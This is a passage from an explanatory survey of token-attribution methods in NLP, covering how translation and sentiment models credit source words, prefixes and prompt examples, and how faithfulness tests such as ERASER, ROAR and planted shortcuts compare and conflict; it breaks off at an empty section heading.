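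The source share after one layer is 0.6. In the next layer, the prefix positions already contain source information, so the source gets credit both directly and through them. Let $S^{(l)}$ hold the direct contributions of the source tokens in layer $l$, and $P^{(l)}$ the contributions of the prefix positions. The source scores $R$ follow from

$$R^{(l)} = P^{(l)} R^{(l-1)} + S^{(l)}, \qquad R^{(1)} = S^{(1)}$$

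and the prefix scores are the product $P^{(L)} \cdots P^{(1)}$ over all $L$ layers. If the second layer takes half its information directly from the source, and every prefix position was 0.6 source after the first layer, the source share is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

This multiplication makes it risky to compare models of different depths. If every layer takes 0.7 from the prefix positions, the final prefix share is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, in a six-layer decoder and 0.7¹², or about 1%, in a twelve-layer one.

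Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to a six-layer German–English model and to M2M-100, the multilingual model from the Dutch example in the first section. The token at the same position contributed only 41% of an encoder output in the German–English model and about 47% in M2M-100, with the rest coming from other tokens.

They also found a possible explanation for why translation models often put a large share of their cross-attention on the source's end-of-sentence token. The weights of an attention head must sum to 1, so a head can't ignore the source by setting them all to zero. But an earlier study had found that the value vectors of the end-of-sentence token and the final punctuation mark are close to zero. Attention to these tokens therefore adds almost nothing, and the residual connection supplies most of the output. In almost every layer, the more attention the end-of-sentence token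 received, the larger the residual's share was.

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the model uses this token to skip the source and let information from the prefix through. That is a reasonable reading, but their evidence is a correlation, and the arithmetic would produce some correlation whatever the reason for the attention. Attending to a near-zero vector takes weight away from the other source tokens, which raises the residual's share.

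The two methods give different results for how much the end-of-sentence token contributes. In the cross-attention that Ferrando and colleagues examined, it contributed almost nothing, whereas Voita and colleagues found that it received much more credit than any other source token. The studies used different models and languages, but the methods' rules for assigning credit may also explain the difference. Voita and colleagues pass relevance through the attention weights as well as the value vectors, while ALTI+ treats the weights as fixed.

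For M2M-100, the source share was much lower for translations from English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish. Zulu and Xhosa each have under a million sentence pairs available for training, while French and Spanish have more than 100 million, so the result fits the earlier finding that more data raises the source share. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a language the model knows poorly acts like a corrupted prefix, but they call for more research.

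ALTI+ stops at the last decoder layer, before the model converts representations to logits. For a given prefix, it therefore gives the same shares whether the next word being explained is *zijn* ("his") or *haar* ("her").

### Why this word and not that one?

A word's score often mixes several kinds of evidence. To predict a pronoun, a model needs evidence that a pronoun fits the grammar at this point, and further evidence about its gender. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, separate the two by asking why the model chose a target $y_t$ instead of a particular alternative, the foil $y_f$. If $q$ is the model's output for a token, such as its logit, and $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$, their contrastive version of leave-one-out is

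$$S^*(x_i) = \big[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\big] - \big[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\big]$$

One of their test sentences is "Katherine can't help herself", with "himself" as the foil. Suppose the logits are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Input | "herself" | "himself" |
|---|---|---|
| "Katherine can't help" | 6 | 3 |
| Without "Katherine" | 4 | 5 |
| Without "help" | 2 | −1 |

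Removing "help" lowers the logits for "herself" and "himself" by 4 each, so its contrastive score is 0. Removing "Katherine" lowers the logit for "herself" by 2 and raises the logit for "himself" by 2, so its contrastive score is 4. "Help" explains why a reflexive pronoun comes next, and "Katherine" explains its gender. Ordinary leave-one-out counts only the change in the logit for "herself", so it gives "help" a score of 4 and "Katherine" only 2, which makes the verb look like the main reason for "herself".

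The same idea works with gradients. The program takes the gradient of $q(y_t) - q(y_f)$ and turns it into word scores as usual, either by taking a norm, which still loses the sign, or by multiplying by the input. A small advantage of contrasts is that the choice between logits and log-probabilities, which can change ordinary scores, makes no difference. The softmax denominators cancel, so the difference between two logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

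The choice of foil affects which input words get credit. For the input "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2, a 2019 language model, predicted "barking". When the foil was "crying", the contrastive scores pointed to "dog", and when it was "walking", they pointed to "stop". The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so the person who wants the explanation has to choose which one to use as the foil.

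Yin and Neubig tested the scores on GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, another English model, using pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical choice. For each pair, a rule picked the word that determines the right choice, such as "Katherine". Overall, the contrastive scores ranked these words higher than ordinary scores did, and the ordinary scores did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction. However, the test assumes that the models rely on the words that determine the right choice grammatically. If GPT-2 predicted a pronoun for another reason, a faithful explanation would score badly.

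### Clues in earlier sentences

Sometimes a translation depends on a word outside the source sentence. Translating "It was closed for the season" into German requires a masculine pronoun if "it" refers to an amusement park, because *Vergnügungspark* is masculine. When a pronoun's antecedent (the word it refers to) is in an earlier sentence, a model can find the antecedent only if it receives that sentence as context, and even then it may not use the context.

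*On Measuring Context Utilization in Document-Level MT Systems* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) used ALTI+ to measure how much credit goes to antecedents when a model predicts an ambiguous pronoun. It compared three small encoder-decoder Transformers, giving each up to five earlier sentences and their translations. The first was trained only on single sentences. The second was trained with the context and the current sentence joined in one encoder, and the third had separate encoders for them. Accuracy in the table is how often the model rated the correct pronoun above a wrong one.

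| Model | German: antecedent share | German: all context | German: accuracy | French: antecedent share | French: all context | French: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on single sentences | 1.69% | 89.71% | 47% | 3.57% | 84.38% | 81% |
| One encoder | 2.86% | 78.09% | 58% | 2.59% | 76.19% | 85% |
| Separate encoders | 0.07% | 2.36% | 43% | 0.25% | 3.07% | 75% |

The model with separate encoders almost ignored the context and was no more accurate with it than without it. A second experiment, in which Mohammed and Niculae replaced the context with random tokens, supports this result. The BLEU score of this model's German translations stayed at 23.7, while the one-encoder model's fell from 23.3 to 20.2. The model with separate encoders therefore had the better BLEU score even though it hardly used the context.

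The differences between the other two models are harder to interpret. The model trained on single sentences gave the context more credit than the one-encoder model in both languages, and in French it also gave the antecedents more credit, but it had lower accuracy. The 2.86% share is much larger than 0.07%, but not far above what an equal split would give. Sentences in the German test average about 8.5 tokens, so the whole input has roughly 100, and an antecedent with one word in each language would get about 2% if all the tokens shared the credit equally.

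Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, don't assume in advance that a pronoun is the word to explain. Their framework, PECoRe, first looks for output tokens that depend on the context. The model translates a sentence with its context, and then the program makes it go through the same translation again without the context. At each token, the program compares the two probability distributions over the vocabulary $V$ using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

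$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{y \in V} P_{\text{ctx}}(y) \log \frac{P_{\text{ctx}}(y)}{P_{\text{no-ctx}}(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the context makes no difference, and grows as the distributions become more different. PECoRe marks a token as context-sensitive if its divergence is well above the average for the translation. It then computes gradients of the divergence, or of a difference in probability, to find which context words account for the change. The comparison is again contrastive, but the alternative comes from the model's own prediction without the context.

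In one passage translated into French, a "mob of market women" forces a king and "Madam Elizabeth" back to Paris, and the next sentence includes "they traveled back to Paris". Without context, the model correctly translated "they" as *ils*, the form for men and for mixed groups. With context, it wrote *elles*, the form for women only. PECoRe marked *elles* as context-sensitive and traced it to the market women, which suggests that the model picked the wrong antecedent. In another translation, a rugby score of 26-00 became "26:00", an error that a test restricted to pronouns would have missed. PECoRe traced the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the previous sentence.

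Because the threshold is relative to each translation, PECoRe will usually mark some tokens even when the context hardly matters. Sarti and colleagues also tried a simpler way to find context-sensitive tokens, based on the context's share of the total gradient score. Its results matched human labels poorly, while those from the divergence matched much better. A large context share is therefore a poor sign that the context changed a particular word.

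### Examples in the prompt

A prompted language model has more inputs to credit, because the prompt often contains several example translations before the sentence to translate. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) used ALTI to study prompts with five examples. For every output token, they added up the scores within each part of the prompt, such as the source side of the first example, and then averaged these totals over the translation.

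They compared Llama-2 7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, with versions of Tower 7B, which is Llama-2 trained further for translation. About a third of Tower's additional training text was parallel data, meaning sentences paired with their translations. The languages were English, German and Russian.

In Tower's translations, the sentence to translate contributed more than any single part of an example. As in the encoder-decoder models, the prefix gained influence as it grew, and the source lost some towards the end. In all the models, the source side of an example contributed more than its translation.

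Earlier examples also tended to contribute more than later ones. The models without training on parallel data were Llama-2 and a version of Tower that had trained on the same amount of text in single languages. For these models, the first example contributed the most in over 95% of German-to-English cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Training on parallel data reduced the total influence of the examples, and the first example contributed the most slightly less often.

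Part of this pattern may come from the structure of decoder-only models. Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so early tokens have more routes to the output. For example, if each of three tokens draws equally on all the tokens available to it in both layers of a two-layer model, multiplying the layers' weights attributes 61% of the final position to the first token, 28% to the second and 11% to the third.

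Two experiments by Zaranis and colleagues indicate that content matters as well. When they put a short task description before the examples, it received very little credit despite coming first. When they replaced the last example with the test sentence and its correct translation, the first example received the most credit much less often, especially in the Tower models. In models not trained on parallel data, it still received the most credit far more often than chance. The researchers suggest that the first example also indicates which languages and format to use.

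In one German-to-English case, Tower copied the translation in the first example exactly, and the source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as that example. Llama-2 translated the same sentence correctly, and its shares followed the usual pattern. The study covers only 7-billion-parameter models from one family, because ALTI needs a lot of memory. Zaranis and colleagues leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

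A prompt can contain earlier sentences of the document in place of the examples. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, tested five language models with such prompts on ambiguous pronouns, using leave-one-out and a version of ALTI that traces credit from the logit. Antecedents received the smallest share of the credit in the two best translators, EuroLLM-9B and TowerInstruct 7B, although the differences between models were not striking.

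An antecedent with a small share of the credit can still affect the choice of pronoun. Mohammed and Niculae also replaced antecedents with words of a different gender and counted how often the models still produced the original pronoun. In French, that rate fell from 36.7% to 25.4% for EuroLLM and from 39.5% to 29.3% for TowerInstruct, the two models in which the antecedent received the least credit. The antecedent therefore affected the pronoun in at least some of their translations.

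## Do the scores reflect what a sentiment classifier computes?

A word with a small share of the credit can still determine an output, as some antecedents did for French pronouns. Researchers therefore need evidence from outside the scores to tell whether the scores are faithful. This evidence is easiest to get for a sentiment classifier, because it makes only one prediction per text. If the scores are faithful, removing the top-scored words should lower the model's confidence in its label.

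### Two measures

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures, which Sanyal and Ren and Enguehard later used to compare versions of integrated gradients. (ERASER also contains human markings of the evidence for each label, but these measures compare the scores only with the model.) Let $r$ be the top-scored words, called the rationale, and $P(x)$ the probability that the model gives its predicted label on the full text. Then

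$$\text{comprehensiveness} = P(x) - P(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = P(x) - P(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the rationale. A high comprehensiveness means that the prediction suffers when the rationale disappears. A low sufficiency means that the rationale alone supports the prediction almost as well as the whole text does, and a negative one means that the model became more confident.

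If "not" is the rationale for the toy classifier's prediction on "not bad", and the logit is used in place of the probability, removing "not" leaves "bad", with a logit of −3, so comprehensiveness is 2 − (−3) = 5. Keeping only "not" gives a logit of −1, so sufficiency is 2 − (−1) = 3. For "bad", comprehensiveness is 3 and sufficiency is 5. "Not" is the better rationale on both measures, but neither word scores well on sufficiency, because the classifier predicts "negative" for each word alone and "positive" only for the pair. A poor sufficiency score can therefore result from requiring a short rationale, not from the method that chose the words.

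The length of the rationale has to come from somewhere. DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. On film reviews with an average of 774 tokens, they tested a classifier that feeds BERT's output into an LSTM:

| Source of the scores | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
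| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |

All three methods beat random scores, and LIME was best on both measures. But removing LIME's top words lowered the probability by only 0.187 on average, perhaps because reviewers state their verdict several times in a long review.

### A wider comparison

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared more methods on more models. They trained BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which detects short patterns of words, five times each from different random starting weights. Two of their three datasets concern sentiment. One has about 1,800 film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and the other has about 27,500 tweets averaging 20 tokens.

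The methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation (which discards negative gradients at each ReLU), leave-one-out, LIME, and Shapley values estimated from random samples. For the gradient methods, they tried both the mean and the L2 norm over the embedding dimensions. They then measured five properties:

- Faithfulness: how far the classifier's F1 score falls as mask tokens replace 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the words, starting with the top-scored ones.
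- Agreement with the words that people marked.
- Confidence indication: how well the scores predict the model's confidence in its label.
- Rationale consistency: whether two models with similar internal activations for a text also get similar scores for it.
- Dataset consistency: whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model also get similar scores.

Averaged over these properties, a gradient method came first or second for every combination of model and dataset. But the average combines faithfulness with agreement with people, which measures plausibility. Atanasova and colleagues found that models with high scores on one did not necessarily score high on the other.

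The gradient methods look worse when judged on faithfulness alone. The table gives the area under the curve of F1 against the share of masked words. A smaller area means F1 fell sooner, so lower is better.

| Method | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, reviews | CNN, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 49.1 | 39.3 | 49.0 | 35.7 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 50.2 | 37.0 | 49.2 | 35.9 |
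| Gradient times input, mean | 64.5 | 55.5 | 62.1 | 64.5 |
| LIME | 59.0 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 65.8 |
| Shapley sampling | 65.8 | 53.0 | 59.7 | 64.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 69.0 | 52.2 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Random scores | 49.3 | 56.5 | 49.3 | 56.5 |

On tweets, the L2 norms clearly beat random scores. On film reviews, they do no better than random, with differences of about a point or less and standard deviations of five to nine points. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based explanations are best for all three models and all three tasks. That is a fair ranking of the methods, but by this measure the best methods were no more faithful than chance for BERT and the CNN on long reviews.

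The LSTM seems to be an exception, with areas of about 36 on reviews for the L2 norms, but the smaller areas may just reflect a weaker classifier. Its F1 score on intact reviews was only 0.57, compared with 0.86 for BERT, and the paper gives a single random score per dataset for all the models.

Several methods oddly did much worse than random on reviews. For example, BERT was more accurate after the words that leave-one-out ranked highest were masked than after random words were masked. This could happen if masks disturb the model in a way that depends little on the information they hide, so that their position matters too.

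### Texts the model never saw

A review with a fifth of its words missing is off-distribution, since the classifier's training data contained nothing like it. A common objection to removal tests is that we can't tell whether performance fell because the model lost information or because the text was strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that this objection is too weak because, for one trained model, there is no ambiguity that replacing the words changed the output.

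Their own objection is that a model's response to a strange input depends on chance. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains it by replacing each word with the mask token. The classifier was never trained to classify the mask, so its prediction for the mask depends largely on things like the random starting weights. Say that two training runs produce models that both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but the first model gives the mask 0.90 and the second gives it 0.20. The leave-one-out score for "superb" is then 0.05 in the first model and 0.75 in the second, even though both learned the same thing about the word. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, and here it doesn't. A test score that relies on masking has the same problem.

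Hase and colleagues measured how much the way of removing words matters. They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on SST2, removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens, and compared accuracy across five ways of removing them. The best two were the mask token and a setting that stops the model from attending to the missing tokens. With BERT, zero embeddings gave up to 10.45 points lower accuracy than the mask token. With RoBERTa, deleting the tokens gave up to 4.72 points lower accuracy than blocking attention to them. The same tokens were missing each time, so only the way of removing them can explain the gaps. (Atanasova and colleagues used zero as the replacement value for leave-one-out, which may have contributed to its poor results.)

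The fifth method filled the gaps with words from a language model and averaged the predictions. Its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method. Hase and colleagues treat low accuracy as a sign that the inputs are off-distribution, but that inference is doubtful here because a language model may well replace "superb" with "dreadful", which produces a normal sentence with the opposite label.

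### Training on incomplete texts

If missing words are the problem, one remedy is to train the model on texts with missing words. Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch, with the original label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. In their test on sentence inference, it raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points and eliminated nearly all the differences between ways of removing words.

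Training on incomplete texts also changed the test scores. On five datasets of question answering, fact checking and inference, Hase and colleagues searched for good rationales by trying random sets of words and keeping the best set. The rationales they found had much higher comprehensiveness for ordinary models than for models trained on incomplete texts, by up to 24 points. They explain that strange inputs can more easily push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. That is probably part of the reason. But while the training makes the test cleaner, it also changes the model, which may learn to use more of the duplicate evidence in a text. Removing a few words would then really have less effect on its prediction.

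Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, train a new model after each removal instead. Their starting point is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", a test from image classification:

1. Score the words of every text in the dataset.
2. Replace the top-scored 10% with mask tokens.
3. Train a new model on the masked texts and measure its performance.
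4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with those from masking random words.

The new model's training texts contained many masks, so masks are no longer unusual input. If the scores picked out important words, masking those words should make the model do worse than one trained on randomly masked texts.

Duplicate evidence can make this test unreliable. Suppose a reviewer calls a film "great" and then says they liked it. The scores correctly put "great" first, and step 2 masks it, but the new model learns to use "liked" and performs as well as before. Madsen and colleagues therefore recompute the scores with the new model after each round, so that "liked" is masked next. They tested this recursive version on artificial data with 16 features, where 4 carried the same information and the rest carried none. Its results matched those of the ideal order of removal, unlike plain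 ROAR's.

They applied the recursive test to attention, gradients (with the L2 norm), gradient times input and integrated gradients on eight datasets, including SST and IMDB. The models were RoBERTa and a bidirectional LSTM, and they tested attention only on the LSTM. No method was consistently best, and each one's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task. Integrated gradients took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients, which its results rarely justified. However, they used the zero baseline, and Enguehard later found that a mask baseline greatly improves integrated gradients, so the comparison may understate how well the method can perform.

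A more basic drawback of retraining is that the test measures different models from the one the scores explain. If a word carries information about the label, removing it may make a new model less accurate even if the original classifier never used the word. The test also can't be used to check a single explanation, because it evaluates a method by its scores for an entire dataset.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive masking but drops the retraining. The classifier learns to handle masked texts during fine-tuning, so the same model can be used for prediction, explanation and testing. After each round of masking, a statistical check determines whether the masked text still resembles the training data. A method passes only if performance falls below the level for random masking. The procedure can also assess a single explanation. The paper argues that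 methods like leave-one-out are valid only for models trained this way, because those methods mask words to produce their scores.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the masking earlier, while the model learns language. Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, is trained with each token masked with probability $t$, which varies from 0 to 1, so it has seen texts with anywhere from none to all of their words missing. The paper states that this makes the removal of words in-distribution "by construction". That seems right for words removed at random, but an explanation removes particular words, and random masking will seldom hide every word of praise in a long review and leave the rest alone. A check on the masked texts would therefore still be useful.

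### Tests with known answers

Bastings and colleagues avoided removing words by planting a shortcut, the invented token described in the first section. The L2 norm of the gradient identified that token in 99% of cases for BERT, while gradient times input was reliable only for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues also planted harder shortcuts, including pairs of tokens whose order determined the label.

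This design is strong because the right answer comes from the data and the model's behaviour, not from another explanation method. Madsen and colleagues consider it the most valid of the tests that existed before theirs, but they caution that a model may behave very differently on texts with a shortcut than on ordinary texts. A single token that settles the label is the simplest possible case. In a real review, many words contribute, some of them only in combination, as in "not bad". The 99% success rate is therefore a good reason to use gradient norms to look for a suspicious token in a BERT classifier, but a much weaker reason to trust them on such phrases.

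Different kinds of test agree at least partly for BERT on short texts, since the norms also did well when Atanasova and colleagues masked words in tweets.

### Why the verdicts conflict

Using film reviews from the same annotated collection, DeYoung and colleagues found LIME more faithful than gradients, while Atanasova and colleagues found the reverse. The two studies used different classifiers and different tests. DeYoung and colleagues measured the probability of the predicted label after removing the top 1% to 50% of tokens, or after keeping only those. Atanasova and colleagues masked 10% to 100% of the tokens and measured F1. Any of these differences could have changed which method appeared more faithful.

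Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Neely and colleagues reported in 2021 that attention, LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two variants of SHAP mostly failed to agree on how to rank words. They concluded that agreement with another method is not a valid test of quality, which also undermines the correlations that Jain and Wallace used against attention. Two methods can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things. For example, leave-one-out scores the words in "not bad" at 5 and 3, while Shapley values score them at 2 and 0.

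The tests have weaknesses too. In 2024, Hsia and colleagues showed that they could greatly improve a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. They exploited the difference in appearance between complete texts and texts with missing words. For example, a program wrapped around a sentiment classifier could pass on the classifier's answer for a normal review but reverse it whenever the text seems to have words missing. Comprehensiveness would then be very high for almost any choice of words, because removing them triggers the reversal.

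Someone can also optimise the explanation for the test. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, each method could use about 1,000 runs of the model per explanation. Random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the one with the best sufficiency, beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A search that improved its sets step by step did better still. Hase and colleagues recommend that search for models trained on incomplete texts. With an ordinary model, the winning set may just be a strange input that happens to make the model confident.

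Even without any such tricks, reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure called infidelity. Infidelity treats the scores $\phi$ as predictions of what happens when the input changes. If $I$ is the part of the input that a change takes away and $s$ is the model's output, then

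$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The first term is the drop that the scores predict and the second is the drop that occurs, so lower is better.

Their proof is a small example with four features, each either present or absent. The output is 20 with all four present. Removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Removing two together can lower it by much more than the sum of their separate drops, so the features interact. The table compares three explanations on infidelity, with one feature removed at a time, and on the other two measures, for the two top-scored features.

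| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it is the worst of the three on the other two measures. This happens even though adding a feature never lowers the model's output.

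The choice of input changes can reverse a ranking even within one measure. For "not bad", removing "not" lowers the logit by 5, removing "bad" lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 2.

| Scores for "not" and "bad" | Squared error, "not" removed | Squared error, "bad" removed | Squared error, both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 36 |
| Shapley values: 2 and 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

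If the test removes one word at a time, leave-one-out has an infidelity of 0 and Shapley values have an infidelity of 9. If it also removes both words together, the average infidelity is 12 for leave-one-out and 6 for Shapley values, so Shapley values do better.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation has to be accurate about the model, but a list of scores can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that the prediction needs the top words, that those words are enough by themselves, or that the scores predict the effect of changing each word. In their view, people should choose which interpretation to test based on the explanation's purpose, and justify the test by that purpose.

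The main example is lending. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 evenly, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the applicant's credit use was recorded incorrectly, nothing in the notice would suggest checking it.

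Scoring each factor by the effect of changing it alone is not always better. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets credit. A review with both "superb" and "wonderful" resembles this case, while "not bad" resembles the earlier one.

### What no score can settle

Sarpong and Commey also cite a 2024 impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, as integrated gradients and Shapley values are. A method is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two others', that model's scores are the sums of their scores. The theorem also requires a sufficiently rich family of possible models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these conditions, a person who tries to infer certain facts about a model's behaviour from the scores can do no better than random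 guessing. Such facts include how the output responds to a small change in a feature and whether the model relies on a spurious feature. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem more broadly, as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

The toy classifier illustrates why. For "not bad", both methods give "not" a score of 2 and "bad" a score of 0. They give the same scores for a second classifier with the logit $2a$, which ignores "bad". Deleting "bad" lowers the first classifier's logit from 2 to −1 but leaves the second's unchanged. Any rule that uses only the scores to predict whether deleting "bad" changes the output must treat the two classifiers alike. If it answers "yes" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for the first and $1-p$ for the second, so its average accuracy is one half for any $p$.

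The theorem concerns what can happen across all the models in a family. The scores may still be useful for classifiers produced by ordinary training, but experiments such as planted shortcuts are needed to find out. The theorem doesn't apply to methods that lack completeness. Leave-one-out, for example, gives "bad" a score of 3 in the first classifier and 0 in the second, so its scores distinguish the two, although it would miss a word that duplicates another.

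The theorem also matters less once someone has a specific question. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that running the model repeatedly may then work better than a complicated attribution method. Finding out whether "bad" affects this prediction takes one extra run. A developer who suspects that a film-review classifier relies on actors' names can swap the names in a few hundred reviews and count how often the label changes.

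## Do the scores reflect what a translation model computes?

Changing a word and checking the label works for a review, but in translation, changing one source word can alter an output token and, through it, every later one. Suppose deleting "The" from "The teacher loses her job" makes a model begin with *Lerares* ("female teacher") instead of *De leraar*. The pronoun may then change from *zijn* ("his") to *haar* ("her") because of the new noun, even if "The" had no direct effect on it.

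Keeping the original translation fixed avoids this problem, but then the prefix can make up for the missing word. Deleting "teacher" may barely change the probabilities of later tokens if *leraar* is still in the prefix.

### Masking the top-ranked source words

He, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance*, scored the source words with integrated gradients, using a zero baseline and 300 steps, and summed each word's scores over all the output tokens. They then altered the top-ranked words by deleting them, masking them with zero vectors, or replacing each with another word of the same part of speech. Finally, they had the model translate the altered sentence from scratch and measured how far its BLEU score fell.

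In Chinese-to-English translation with a Transformer, altering the five words ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered BLEU by over 4 points more than altering five random words, and by about 1 point more than altering the words with the most attention. Choosing nouns, verbs and adjectives, or frequent words, was only slightly better than choosing at random. Integrated gradients also performed best when He and colleagues masked words for a recurrent model and for translation between English and French or Japanese.

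Masking the top five words cut the Transformer's BLEU by 55% and the recurrent model's by 64%. Much of this loss would probably occur whichever five words were masked. The Transformer scored 23.57 on a sample of 500 sentences, so a 55% fall is about 13 points, and masking random words would account for up to 9 of those points.

The mask was the same zero vector that served as the baseline, which could favour integrated gradients. But integrated gradients also did best when He and colleagues deleted or replaced words, so the shared zero vector can't fully explain its advantage. They also tried leave-one-out, which scores each word by the BLEU lost when only that word is masked. It did better than integrated gradients when one word was masked, since that is what it measures, but worse when two or more were.

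The main weakness of this test is that BLEU compares the output with a human translation, not with the model's original output. If a source word causes a mistranslation, masking it may leave BLEU unchanged or raise it, although the word influenced the model. BLEU also favours source words that correspond to several target words. In the Chinese sentences, words with two or more English counterparts made up 8.7% of the words but received 14.6% of the importance. He and colleagues had expected this because such words contribute more to the translation's length and to BLEU. The results are therefore good evidence that integrated gradients finds words that matter for translation quality, but weaker evidence about how the model chose any particular token.

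### Predicting each token from a few words

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, tested the scores for one output token at a time. For each token, they kept only the top-scored source word and the top-scored prefix word. They then trained a surrogate, a separate model that sees only these words, to predict the token that the translation model had chosen. If $W_t$ is the pair of words for token $\hat{y}_t$ and $Q$ is the surrogate's probability, the result over $N$ test tokens is the perplexity:

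$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_t \log Q(\hat{y}_t \mid W_t)\Big)$$

A perplexity of 5.5 means that the surrogate is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 5.5 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

A surrogate is needed because the translation model fails on such reduced inputs. The first column of results below comes from the original Transformer with all the other words masked, and the rest come from surrogates. The first two columns are for a small German–English dataset, and the last three are for larger datasets, all with English as the target language.

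| Method | Original model | Surrogate | German, large | Chinese, large | French, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 54.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 4.1 |
| Gradient, L1 norm | 193.4 | 10.7 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 11.8 |
| Attention | 196.9 | 13.8 | 17.0 | 27.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradient times input | 13,400 | 119.5 | 197.4 | 263.5 | 163.7 |

The small dataset has a vocabulary of 8,876 tokens, so a perplexity of 13,400 is worse than giving every token the same probability. The original model's results were also unstable. When Li and colleagues drew random samples from a Chinese–English test set, the original model produced the same ranking of the four methods in only 53% to 75% of cases, depending on the sample size, compared with at least 97% for the surrogates.

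For the Transformer, the surrogates ranked the methods the same way on all six datasets, with leave-one-out first and gradient times input last. Gradient times input also did badly for BERT in the planted-shortcut test. Allowing more words per token lowered the perplexity but didn't change the ranking. Unlike a comparison with human word alignments, the surrogate test can cover output tokens that correspond to no source word, such as "as a result of" in one Chinese example.

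However, a surrogate can succeed using words that the translation model never used. If the source contains *Vereinigte Staaten* ("United States"), a surrogate could predict "States" from either word because the two usually occur together. Retraining a classifier on masked texts has the same weakness. Li and colleagues found that leave-one-out selected combinations of words that recurred more often across sentences, which they suggest may explain its success. A surrogate learns regular combinations more easily, so leave-one-out may lead partly because the words it selected were more predictable.

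### Changing the attention weights

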